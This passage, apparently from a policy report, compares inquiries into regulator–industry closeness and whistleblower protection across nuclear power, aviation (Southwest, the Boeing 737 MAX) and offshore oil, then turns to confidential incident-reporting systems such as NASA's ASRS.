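The most important warning before the accident came from inside Tepco. Okuyama reconstructs it from court records in *TEPCO and its governance*. In the spring of 2008 a Tepco subsidiary calculated, using a government body's assessment of earthquakes, that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach Fukushima Daiichi, which stood 10 metres above the sea. Tepco's civil engineers began to plan a breakwater and a seawall.

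On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the second most senior manager in the nuclear division, decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the question and to keep the old design height until it answered. Makoto Takao, who managed the engineers, later testified that he "lost heart". A colleague saw the decision as a way to delay. In 2009 the engineers proposed a team from several departments to work on the problem, and the company rejected that too.

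The government's committee had already established in its interim report that Tepco did not give the agency the new estimate until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. Prosecutors uncovered the details of the engineers' side of the story in 2012 and 2013, but the public learned them only between 2017 and 2019, when the engineers testified in court. Okuyama found none of these details in the earlier inquiries.

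This reporting failure involved no falsification. The engineers had a calculation and their managers had a reason to wait. A whistleblower law that protects reports of violations might not have helped the engineers. A regulator with its own experts might have asked for the calculation in 2008, or a friendly inspector might have heard about it informally. The agency was close to Tepco's management, and former agency officials held senior posts at the company, but this kind of closeness did not give the agency access to what the engineers knew.

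### Hamaoka and the new regulator

Japan abolished the old agency in 2012 and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission outside the economics ministry. In the Hamaoka case, the new authority protected its informant, as described earlier, but it had not discovered the problem itself. In September 2023, seventeen months before the tip, it had approved Chubu Electric's estimate of the strongest likely shaking at the plant, according to ARY News' *Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks*. The company had applied to restart two reactors there in 2014 and 2015. Republic World (2026) reports the whistleblower's claim that the company had supplied fabricated data for years.

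When Chubu Electric admitted the fabrication in December 2025, the authority suspended its review of the reactors. In July 2026, the authority's staff announced that the company had overwritten data after the investigation started, and the authority's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said he suspected a cover-up, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026). Nuclear Engineering International reports that he told reporters he sensed "malicious intent".

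When a regulator questions a company quietly for months to protect a source, the company has time to alter its records. An unannounced visit on the first day would have protected the data better but might have exposed the source. Copying records from many departments at once, under the pretext of a routine audit, might have protected both.

The authority's independence from the ministry therefore seems to have improved the treatment of the informant. It did less to help the authority find a fault in the operator's calculation, which the authority could not easily repeat.

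### Millstone and the American law

Federal law has protected American nuclear workers from retaliation since 1978, under what is now section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act. If a plant owner or contractor dismisses an employee after she raises a safety concern, she has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor. She has to show that raising the concern contributed to her dismissal. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. If it can't, the department can order it to take her back and pay her lost wages.

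The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has a parallel rule, 10 CFR 50.7, that forbids the same retaliation. The NRC can fine a company that breaks the rule but cannot give anyone their job back. The Department of Labor can, but it does not inspect reactors. An engineer with a safety concern may therefore have to take the concern to the NRC and her employment case to the Department of Labor.

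*Nuclear Warriors*, Eric Pooley's 1996 cover article in Time, describes the case of George Galatis, a senior engineer at Northeast Utilities, which ran the Millstone plant in Connecticut. In March 1992 Galatis noticed that crews at Millstone 1 moved all of the reactor's fuel into the storage pool every time they refuelled. The plant's safety documents assumed that they would normally move about a third. The documents also required them to let the fuel cool for 250 hours first, but they had sometimes started after 65. If the pool's cooling system failed with that much hot fuel in it, the backup might not be able to cool it. The practice saved up to two weeks per refuelling, and each idle day cost the company about half a million dollars for replacement power.

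Galatis argued with his superiors for nearly two years. In January 1994 he went to the NRC and learned that its officials had known about the practice for years and had not stopped it. He told Pooley that he was subtly harassed at work. The company lowered his performance rating and sent his personnel file to its lawyers. In August 1995 he and an activist group filed a formal petition asking the NRC to suspend the plant's licence. The NRC's inspector general, who answers to Congress as well as to the NRC's chairman, began to investigate the agency's conduct. All three Millstone reactors were out of service by the spring of 1996, and Millstone 1 never ran again.

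In this case the NRC had the access that optimists expect closeness to bring. Its inspectors worked at the plant and could see the fuel being moved, but they didn't recognize that the practice was wrong, because other plants did the same and officials had become used to it. Models of collusion leave out this kind of sincere failure to see a problem. Galatis noticed the problem because he compared the practice with the documents.

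In May 1996, two months after the article, the NRC issued a policy statement on the "safety conscious work environment", in which employees can raise concerns with their managers or the NRC without fear of retaliation. The statement sets out what the NRC expects, but it is not a regulation, so a company cannot be fined merely because its employees are afraid to speak up. At Millstone, the NRC went further and ordered the company to pay for an NRC-approved outside team to oversee how it treated employees with concerns. The team resembled the third party that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, except that the company paid for it.

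The NRC also limits how long its resident inspectors, who have offices inside the plants, may stay at one site, normally to seven years. A new inspector might have asked why Millstone's crews were moving all the fuel at once, but rotation removes inspectors whom workers had started to trust and confide in.

### Davis-Besse

These safeguards were in place when the NRC made its most criticised decision of the following decade. In 2001 several American reactors turned out to have cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. Such a crack can let the tube break away and cooling water escape. In August the NRC asked the owners of vulnerable plants to inspect the tubes by the end of the year or explain why they could wait.

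FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to keep it running until a planned shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff thought the risk too high and drafted an order to close the plant by 31 December 2001. Senior managers at headquarters did not issue the order, and in November 2001 they compromised with the company on a shutdown date of 16 February 2002.

When workers inspected the reactor lid in early March, they found a football-sized hole that nobody had been looking for. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel, leaving less than a centimetre of stainless steel lining to hold back the water.

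The NRC's inspector general published *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* in December 2002. He concluded that the NRC had let the plant keep running in large part because it wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the NRC had in effect required absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. NRC chairman Richard Meserve rejected the first conclusion and maintained that the staff had based the decision on safety.

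This case is the hardest to explain by the regulator's weakness. The NRC had thousands of employees, many with deep technical training, and it had the legal power to close the plant and had drafted an order to do so. If the inspector general was right, its managers gave the company's costs more weight than the draft order did. That fits a broad definition of closeness, though he did not accuse anyone of taking a favour. Rotating the resident inspectors could not have prevented the decision, because the people who made it worked near Washington, not at the plant.

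But the NRC was also relying on false information from FirstEnergy, which had told it that past inspections of the lid were more thorough than they had been. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. The regulator's leniency therefore only partly explains the failure, because a stricter regulator given the same false information might also have waited until February.

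The case of Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer responsible for cleaning the lid in 2000, is difficult to classify. The company fired him in 2002, and he complained under Section 211, the whistleblower law, that it had done so because he had pressed for more thorough work. The NRC banned him from the industry for five years, and in 2008 a jury convicted him of helping to deceive the agency. His supporters considered him a scapegoat. Section 211 works best for people who took no part in the wrongdoing, but those who helped write a false record often know the most about it.

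### South Korea

On 9 February 2012, workers testing the electrical protection at Kori 1, South Korea's oldest reactor, cut off the plant's outside power by mistake during maintenance. The emergency diesel generator failed to start, leaving the plant without power to cool the fuel for 12 minutes. The same kind of failure had led to the meltdowns at Fukushima eleven months earlier.

The plant's managers agreed to tell no one about the event. They did not report it to their head office or the regulator, left it out of the logs, and restarted the reactor in March. The event became known because a member of Busan's city council overheard people discussing it in a restaurant and began to ask questions. The operator informed the regulator on 12 March, and the regulator told the public the next day.

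The Nuclear Safety and Security Commission had nothing obvious to gain from the silence. It was less than five months old and had been set up to be independent of the ministries that promoted nuclear power. It published what it learned within a day and closed the reactor. Its inspectors were stationed at the site, but they missed a total loss of power at half past eight in the evening. Having inspectors at the plant every morning is of little use in an evening incident unless a worker on the shift trusts one of them enough to call.

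A larger scandal began in November 2012, when the government announced that suppliers had forged 60 quality certificates covering more than 7,000 parts. It closed two reactors to replace the parts. In May 2013, after an anonymous tip, the regulator found that someone had faked the test results for safety cables in four newer reactors. These cables carry control signals in an accident and have to withstand steam and radiation. By October, prosecutors had charged 100 people over the forgeries and related bribery, including a former chief executive of the state nuclear operator.

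In the cable case, the close ties were mostly among the organizations the regulator relied on. The cable maker had hired the laboratory that tested its product, and a state-owned engineering company working for the operator was supposed to check the results. Prosecutors accused people at all three of taking part. The regulator saw only the final certificate. Failures in this kind of delegation are hard for a regulator to detect because each signature appears to confirm the one before. An anonymous tip exposed the problem after layers of paid checks had not, and it went to a regulator that had no role in the purchase.

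### What a series of disasters can prove

Inquiries examine failures, which distorts their findings. Suppose a country has 50 plants, 40 of which have close ties with their inspectors, and the ties make no difference to safety. If one plant in ten has a serious failure, there will be five inquiries, and on average four will find close ties. Investigators will be tempted to name those ties as a cause. They could discover that close ties were just as common at plants without serious failures only by examining the other 45.

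Fukushima allows a partial comparison with Onagawa, another company's plant, which was nearer to the earthquake's centre but shut down safely. The parliamentary commission attributed this to "lucky coincidence", according to *Lessons From Fukushima*. The same regulator had overseen both plants, so its closeness to the industry cannot by itself explain why only Fukushima melted down. It may explain why nobody forced Tepco to correct its mistake. The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, traced the disaster more broadly to Japanese habits of obedience and reluctance to question authority. That explanation is also incomplete, because Onagawa's engineers were Japanese too and the managers who let Davis-Besse keep running were not.

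The second distortion is hindsight, which makes the 15.7-metre estimate look like a clearer warning than it was in 2008. It was one calculation based on an assessment that some experts disputed. Japanese courts have since reached different conclusions from the same evidence. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered former Tepco executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to act. The Tokyo High Court reversed the judgment in 2025 because it did not think they could have foreseen the tsunami. Criminal courts acquitted the executives who were tried.

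Hindsight matters less in judging how officials handled a report, because they can protect a name or visit a witness without knowing whether the report is true. The review of the Sugaoka case is therefore more reliable than most verdicts on what a regulator should have foreseen. It assessed what the ministry did with a signed letter whose writer had plainly asked not to be identified until November.

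Inquiries can leave out successful cover-ups as easily as near misses that an engineer reported to an inspector she trusted and that the two of them fixed within a week. When a regulator and an operator hide a fault together and no accident follows, there is usually no inquiry. Tepco's falsification of leak tests stayed secret for ten years, and many of its other falsifications stayed secret for longer. The company reported the nearly 200 that it admitted in 2007 because the ministry asked it to, not because of an accident.

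The cases are better evidence of how oversight can fail than of how often it does. They show that a regulator can expose an informant while trying to check his story, and that its inspectors can watch a dangerous practice for years without objecting. Davis-Besse suggests that expertise and legal power are not enough to make a regulator act on a risk. At Kori, however, managers hid a blackout from a regulator with no dual mandate, and at Hamaoka an independent regulator approved a false estimate. Separating the regulator from the industry would not have solved either problem. In both cases, the regulator needed an insider willing to speak, or measurements that did not come from the company.

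## Inquiries into aviation and offshore oil cases

At Kori and Hamaoka, the regulator depended on someone outside it to speak up, whereas at Southwest Airlines the regulator's own employees spoke up and their managers hindered them. Two other American cases involve different ties between regulator and industry. Boeing employees carried out official checks on the company's aircraft, and in offshore oil, one agency both collected money from the drillers and policed their rigs.

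### Southwest Airlines and the disclosure programme

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to inspect older 737s for fuselage cracks every 4,500 flights. On 14 March 2007 Southwest found it had missed these inspections on 46 aircraft. The next day it told its principal maintenance inspector, the FAA official who supervised its maintenance.

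FAA rules required Southwest to ground the aircraft. But according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), the inspector encouraged the airline to use the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program instead. Under this programme, an airline that reports its own violation and develops a comprehensive solution pays no penalty. The FAA accepted Southwest's report on 19 March.

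By then Southwest claimed it had inspected or grounded every affected aircraft, but it was still flying some without inspecting them. In the eight days after it first told the inspector about the missed inspections, the aircraft made 1,451 flights, roughly four a day each, with about 145,000 passengers. Several landed repeatedly at airports where Southwest could have inspected them. It eventually found cracks in five aircraft. The inspector general estimated that the airline had carried 6 million passengers on overdue aircraft over up to nine months.

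Southwest came forward within a day, so in that respect the programme worked as the optimistic view predicts. But the FAA didn't use the report to make the airline fix its problem. Southwest had violated four safety directives eight times since December 2006, and the FAA kept accepting its solutions without checking that they worked. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, firms that report still pay a reduced fine, but they paid nothing under the FAA's programme. That left the duty to correct the cause as the main deterrent, and the FAA didn't enforce that duty.

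Southwest also had little reason to fear that the FAA would discover a violation on its own. FAA inspectors had not reviewed the airline's system for complying with safety directives since 1999, and they had left 21 key inspections undone for at least five years.

The inspector general described the relationship between the local FAA office and the airline as "overly collaborative". The principal inspector could accept and close a disclosure without a second signature, so his office manager did not realise how serious this disclosure was. Southwest's manager of voluntary disclosures was a former FAA inspector who had reported to the same principal inspector and had moved from the FAA to the airline in two weeks. Since 2003 the FAA had also run a customer service initiative that treated airlines and other companies as customers. The inspector general thought the initiative had unintentionally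 harmed oversight.

### The inspectors who went to Congress

Two FAA inspectors, Bobby Boutris and Douglas Peters, objected. One had raised concerns about Southwest's compliance as early as 2003 and had been urging a full review since 2006. After he complained about the overdue aircraft, the FAA received an anonymous complaint about him and took him off oversight work for five months, although nobody ever substantiated the complaint. The office manager told investigators that, according to the principal inspector, a Southwest representative had sent it.

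By April 2007 an internal review had found that the principal inspector was complicit in letting the aircraft fly. The FAA transferred him to another office and took no enforcement action against Southwest until November. Peters later told Congress that a former manager had come to his office, picked up a photograph of Peters's son and warned Peters not to risk his own career and his wife's.

The two men took their evidence to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which held a hearing in April 2008. By then the FAA had proposed fining Southwest more than $10 million, a record according to MPR News' *Inspector General calls for better airline safety inspections* (2008). The airline settled for $7.5 million the following year.

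The inspector general found similar treatment of an inspector who oversaw Northwest Airlines. FAA managers moved him to office duties after the airline complained about him. They also told him that none of his safety concerns had merit, although some were valid. If a complaint is enough to have an inspector removed, an airline can get rid of one it objects to without bribing anyone.

Among other changes, the inspector general asked the FAA to rotate supervisory inspectors and to set up an independent body to investigate its employees' safety concerns. The FAA called rotation impractical because moving a third of its inspectors every year would cost $12 million a year for principal inspectors alone and $129.3 million for all flight inspectors. Instead of an independent body, it offered a new internal reporting system. The inspector general called this unacceptable because it added another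 process to a system that was already ineffective and "possibly even biased". Congress set up a whistleblower investigation office within the FAA in 2012.

The FAA also defended voluntary disclosure, arguing that it reveals problems the agency might not otherwise learn about. An outside panel appointed by the transportation secretary agreed in 2008 that the voluntary programmes were vital to safety. The inspector general did not propose abolishing them, but he wanted a second official to approve each disclosure, proof that the airline had fixed the cause, and a two-year ban on former inspectors representing airlines they had inspected. The FAA accepted all three recommendations.

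Problems at the FAA's Southwest office continued after its staff and rules changed. A second inspector general's report in 2020 concluded that the FAA had allowed the airline to make more than 150,000 flights, carrying 17.2 million passengers, on aircraft that did not meet safety standards, according to AviationPros' *'Diversion, Distraction and Power'* (2020). Southwest called any suggestion that it would tolerate relaxed standards "absolutely unfounded", as quoted in Fronteras Desk's *FAA Inspector General Issues Report Critical Of FAA, Southwest Airlines*. The FAA accepted the inspector general's findings, and its own later investigation found mismanagement at the office "despite changes to management and staffing". The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *FAA Rushed Oversight of Accidents Caused by Pilot Error* (2022) alerted the president and Congress to inadequate FAA safety reports on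 major incidents at Southwest. The office's failure to improve after a compromised inspector left suggests that he was not the only cause of its problems.

### How Boeing checked its own aircraft

For more than 50 years, American law has let the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency. Manufacturers' engineers know their products better than officials do, and the FAA has too few staff to check everything itself. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how the arrangement changed.

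Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers as its representatives. Many were company employees, and each dealt regularly with an FAA contact. In 2005 the FAA introduced the Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorises companies, and experienced companies can choose their own representatives. Boeing had about 1,500, overseen by an FAA office with about 45 employees, only 24 of them engineers. The representatives now dealt with the FAA's specialists through Boeing's managers, partly because the specialists had been receiving too many queries. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and he thought this check no longer existed.

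In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings from this sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

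### What the delegated engineers knew

The House committee found that Boeing's representatives knew of several problems with the MAX and did not tell the FAA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

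In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 a representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, after a test pilot had struggled with it in flight. Boeing decided that this broke no real requirement and made only minor adjustments. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. In 2017 a representative knew that the alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft, and Boeing continued to deliver them.

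Another dispute concerns a 2013 meeting about what to call MCAS. The minutes include a warning that presenting it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact", and a representative agreed to describe it as part of an existing system. Boeing's lawyer told the committee that the participants had simply decided to keep the name MCAS. The committee replied that, according to the same record, staff were to use the name only internally and describe the software differently to outsiders.

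Not all of these silences broke FAA rules, and representatives had no general duty to pass on their concerns. Boeing's procedures also let them contact the FAA only to clarify technical requirements, according to an international team of regulators that reviewed the certification. Boeing's power over its representatives was open, unlike the secret favours in Tirole's model, because it paid their salaries and managed their careers. But the record doesn't prove that the representatives hid dangers to please their employer. In at least two cases they raised a concern, and colleagues persuaded or overruled them. Boeing's survey of its representatives, which a whistleblower gave to the committee, suggests that many also felt pressure from the company.

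Some FAA staff also knew about the changes to MCAS. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Within hours, the FAA office responsible for pilot training agreed to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. That office did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. Test pilots in another FAA office knew about it because they had taken part in the test flights, but they didn't tell their colleagues.

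In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing the agency's engineers and inspectors also warned its managers that a company under financial pressure would not always find its own product non-compliant. They said the planned reorganisation would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%.

The House committee attributed the FAA's failures to regulatory capture. Its best evidence is that FAA managers who had the facts sided with Boeing against their own experts, including on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. These decisions show the FAA moving toward Boeing's position, but managers can disagree with their experts in good faith, and Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires proof of the industry's intent and influence. The evidence on MCAS mainly shows that the FAA had delegated the work through which it would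 have learned of the danger.

Boeing also admitted in January 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot training office about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them the following year. A more distant regulator could have been deceived too, unless it had tested the software itself.

### The 2020 act and the fear of reprisals

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020, addressed most of these gaps. It required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move flight controls without a pilot's command. It also required the FAA to approve each company's representatives individually. Companies could no longer forbid these representatives to talk to the agency, and managers who interfered with their work faced penalties. The act also expressly extended the aviation whistleblower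 law to people who work for aircraft manufacturers.

Congress ordered an expert panel to check the results. AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in 'Boeing's Safety Journey'* (2024) reports that the panel began work before a door plug blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024. Boeing had by then reorganised how its representatives were managed, and the panel found fewer opportunities for managers to interfere or retaliate. Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024) summarises the panel's further finding that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who loses work first. CNN's *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation* (2024) reports that some representatives told the panel that managers had treated them differently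 and sometimes reassigned them.

The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone. The FAA accepted all of them in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). The law can forbid a manager to punish a representative, but it is harder to prove that a smaller pay rise was a punishment. Representatives have reason to worry about this as long as Boeing sets their pay.

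Other Boeing employees have made public allegations that the company disputes. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the MAX factory, warned the factory's head about production pressure in June 2018 and got a meeting five weeks later. He told Congress that when he suggested halting production, as the military would, the reply was that the military is not a profit-making organisation. Boeing rejected any link between his concerns and the crashes. Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, claimed in 2024 that the company took shortcuts when joining sections of the 787's fuselage and threatened him when he objected. Boeing called his claims about the aircraft's structure inaccurate and said it prohibits retaliation.

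John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing's South Carolina plant, alleged that the plant had lost track of defective parts and punished him for complaining. Boeing denied the allegations, but an FAA review in 2017 upheld some of his concerns about missing parts. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), a paper by advocacy groups that uses aviation as a case study, criticises how long his complaint took. The Labor Department investigated it for nearly four years, and another three passed before lawyers questioned him under oath. He died by suicide in March 2024, during the week of that questioning.

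Wilson and colleagues report that ten more Boeing employees came forward after the death of another whistleblower, Joshua Dean, who had worked for a Boeing supplier. They take this as a sign of widespread problems at the company. They may be right, but heavy news coverage also encourages people to come forward, so the number of new complaints is a poor measure of how much had gone wrong.

### The Minerals Management Service

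The US Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service in 1982 with a dual mandate. The agency leased areas of seabed to oil companies and collected billions of dollars a year from them in royalties and other payments. It also inspected their rigs, which brought in far less money.

The agency's best-known scandal had little to do with safety, because the employees involved did not inspect rigs. In September 2008 the department's inspector general, Earl Devaney, reported that 19 employees had accepted gifts from oil companies. They made up about a third of the staff of a programme that took royalties in the form of oil and sold it.

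The acting inspector general, Mary Kendall, released a second report in May 2010, on safety inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Some had accepted hunting trips, meals and tickets to sports events from companies in the industry. One inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it, and reported no violations. An informant alleged that inspectors had let company staff fill in inspection forms in pencil, then traced over the writing in ink. Investigators examined 556 files and could not establish whether this was true.

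Kendall wrote that many of the inspectors and company employees had known one another since childhood. A two-year ban on changing jobs would not have removed those ties. She found that gifts declined after the agency dismissed a regional supervisor for accepting one in 2007, which suggests that enforcement can change behaviour even where friendships remain.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig lost control of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The presidential commission's report, *Deep Water*, published in January 2011, attributed the blowout to mistakes by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean. One of the worst was misreading a pressure test that should have shown whether the cement had sealed the well. The federal regulator's rules did not require this test or explain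 how to do it.

The commission concluded that the agency had given revenue priority over safety from the start. It also found that the agency lacked the money, training and experience in petroleum engineering to oversee deep-water drilling. As at Fukushima, the effects of conflicting aims are difficult to separate from those of a lack of expertise, especially since an agency that values revenue may choose not to pay for expertise.

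The commission describes one episode in which the agency sought more reports of bad news, but officials above it refused. In 2003 the agency proposed requiring operators to report every unintentional release of gas, because even a small leak can cause an explosion. An industry association objected that this would be too burdensome, and White House budget officials sided with the industry. The final rule of 2006 covered only releases that led to a shutdown of equipment or a process.

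The companies also failed to share what they knew. In December 2009 Transocean nearly lost control of a Shell well in British waters in similar circumstances. It prepared a presentation on the lessons and sent an advisory to some of its North Sea rigs, but neither reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew. Transocean said the two events were too different for the presentation to matter.

In a survey weeks before the explosion, members of the rig's crew expressed fear of reprisals for reporting problems. Offshore oil workers had no federal whistleblower law of their own. The House of Representatives passed a bill to protect them in July 2010, but it never became law.

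Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the division of the agency in May 2010, while the well was still leaking. By October 2011 the department had separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. This removed the conflict between revenue and safety within one agency, but in 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the new safety bureau was still relying on old procedures for investigating incidents.

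### Britain after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Britain's Department of Energy was then responsible for both offshore production and safety. A government committee had endorsed that arrangement in 1980, although two trade union members dissented.

The disaster began when workers started a pump without knowing that others had removed its safety valve for maintenance. A fatal accident on the platform in 1987 had already revealed weaknesses in the permits meant to prevent such mistakes. A department inspector visited about a week before the explosion, partly to follow this up, and left satisfied. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, considered the inspections too superficial to be a useful test of safety.

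Cullen recommended in 1990 that the government give responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, which oversaw workplaces in many industries and had no stake in oil production. The government did so in 1991. Operators then had to get the regulator to accept a "safety case", a document showing that they had identified the major hazards on an installation and could control them. In 1992 Parliament passed a law to protect offshore workers from dismissal and other reprisals for raising safety concerns.

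The American commission found that between 2004 and 2009 the offshore death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, though many of the same companies operated in both. This is consistent with separation having helped, but Britain changed its regulator and its rules at almost the same time, so the comparison can't show which change helped. The British regulator also still depended on operators, who wrote the safety cases.

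### Comparing the cases

Safety information stopped at a different point in each case. Southwest told the FAA about its overdue inspections, and the official who received the report let the aircraft fly. At Boeing, most of the important information stayed with the company's employees, and what reached one FAA office did not reach the others. The Minerals Management Service had too little expertise to ask the right questions, and its wider duties gave it reasons not to slow drilling.

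The remedies therefore address different failures. A second signature might have stopped the Southwest disclosure but would not have revealed the simulator test at Boeing. Letting Boeing's representatives contact the FAA directly would have done little to help offshore inspectors who did not understand deep-water wells. Separating safety from promotion was the main reform in offshore oil, but Congress had already removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, eleven years before Southwest's missed inspections.

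At Southwest, at Boeing and in the British dispute of 1980, people who worked on the problem had raised concerns before the public heard of it. In each American case, an inspector general or a body outside the agency did much to expose the regulator's part in the failure. The regulator was a poor judge of its own closeness to industry. FAA managers knew in April 2007 what their principal inspector had done, but they left Southwest unpunished for months.

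Like the nuclear inquiries, these inquiries began with failures or scandals, so they can't show how often close cooperation works. The usual reply is that several independent inquiries reached similar conclusions. According to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation, separate investigations of the Southwest affair by the inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel and the House committee all found serious problems in the relationship between airlines and FAA inspectors. Their agreement makes it less likely that the findings resulted from one investigator's misreading of the documents or political motive. But it is weaker evidence than three unrelated cases would be, because the investigators examined the same events and relied on some of the same witnesses. Evidence of how cooperation ordinarily works has to come from other sources, such as NASA's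 confidential aviation reports.

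## Records of incident-reporting systems

A reporting system collects reports of thousands of events that no inquiry will examine. Over the past fifty years, several industries have changed who receives these reports or what the recipient may do with them. Comparing the number of reports before and after such a change gives some idea of what people will tell a regulator and under what conditions.

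### Why pilots would not write to the FAA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026), the newsletter of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), reports that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline, United, warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. In *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, Linda Connell, who directed the ASRS until 2018, says United also told the FAA, which "didn't know what to do with the information".

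The FAA started its own reporting programme on 30 April 1975. On an early form, the FAA promised not to discipline anyone involved in an incident reported within five days, except for accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence and wilful misconduct. According to Connell, the programme received no reports in its first six months, and the pilots' union told the FAA that it could not be the one to receive them. *ASRS*, NASA's account of the system's first 25 years, explains that the FAA realised its power to punish would discourage people from reporting. It therefore asked NASA, which has no authority over pilots or airlines, to collect the reports instead.

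NASA began running its Aviation Safety Reporting System on 15 April 1976. *NASA aviation safety reporting system* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) lists a total of 1,464 reports in the first three months. NASA sent 130 bulletins about possible hazards and got answers to 108 of them. In 70 cases, somebody was already acting on the problem.

The FAA had offered immunity from the start, so the change of recipient probably explains much of the rise in reports. But pilots and other users also helped to shape the new version, and the FAA's deputy administrator insisted on stronger immunity. The figure of zero comes from a director who joined NASA around 1981, so she did not see the first programme herself.

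### What happens to a NASA report

Suppose a pilot flies at the wrong altitude by mistake and reports it to NASA on a form with a strip that carries her name and contact details. NASA's analysts first check whether she has described a crime or an accident. If she has, they send the report to the authorities with her name still on it. Otherwise, they may call her with questions before they stamp the strip with the date and return it to her without keeping a copy. They then delete everything from her account that could identify her or anyone else she mentions, and the public database lists her airport as "ZZZ".

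The FAA has agreed not to ask NASA for the original reports, and it may use only reports about crimes and accidents for enforcement. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that nobody has ever breached confidentiality under NASA's management.

The pilot can use the stamped strip if the FAA learns of her mistake from someone else, such as a controller who saw it on radar. The FAA can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she can prove she reported to NASA within ten days. Her violation must have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found her in violation of its rules during the previous five years.

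This works much like the reduced fine in Kaplow and Shavell's model, with the fine set at zero. A pilot who thinks a controller may have noticed her mistake has a strong reason to file. But Connell told AOPA that about 42% of reports involve no broken rules, so many people must have other motives for filing.

The system received about 3,000 reports a year at first and 32,000 by the late 1990s, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). It received 94,302 in 2017. According to AIN (2025), it averaged 11,000 a month in 2025, which comes to about 132,000 a year. Some of this growth may come from copied reports, because the FAA lets organisations transfer reports from their internal systems straight to NASA.

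Pilots write most of the reports. Of the 8,846 NASA received in February 2026, 6,113 came from airline, charter and private pilots and only 260 from mechanics. The system is therefore much better at detecting misunderstood clearances than missed fuselage inspections like those at Southwest.

An intermediary can also report hazards that the regulator helped to create. Pilots told NASA that the mirrors of an FAA-approved solar power plant in the California desert were dazzling them. NASA issued an alert, which also reached the state's energy commission, and the operators eventually repositioned the mirrors. However, NASA is not fully independent of the FAA, which pays for collecting and analysing the reports. Connell said in 2018 that the budget had not grown since 1997, although the number of reports had roughly tripled.

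### Airlines, unions and the FAA in one room

The airlines' Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs), by contrast, include the regulator. An airline, its employees' union and the FAA sign an agreement that sets out what employees can report and what protection they get. A committee with a member from each party reads the reports and decides, normally by consensus, which to accept and what the airline should fix. The agreements exclude deliberate violations and crimes.

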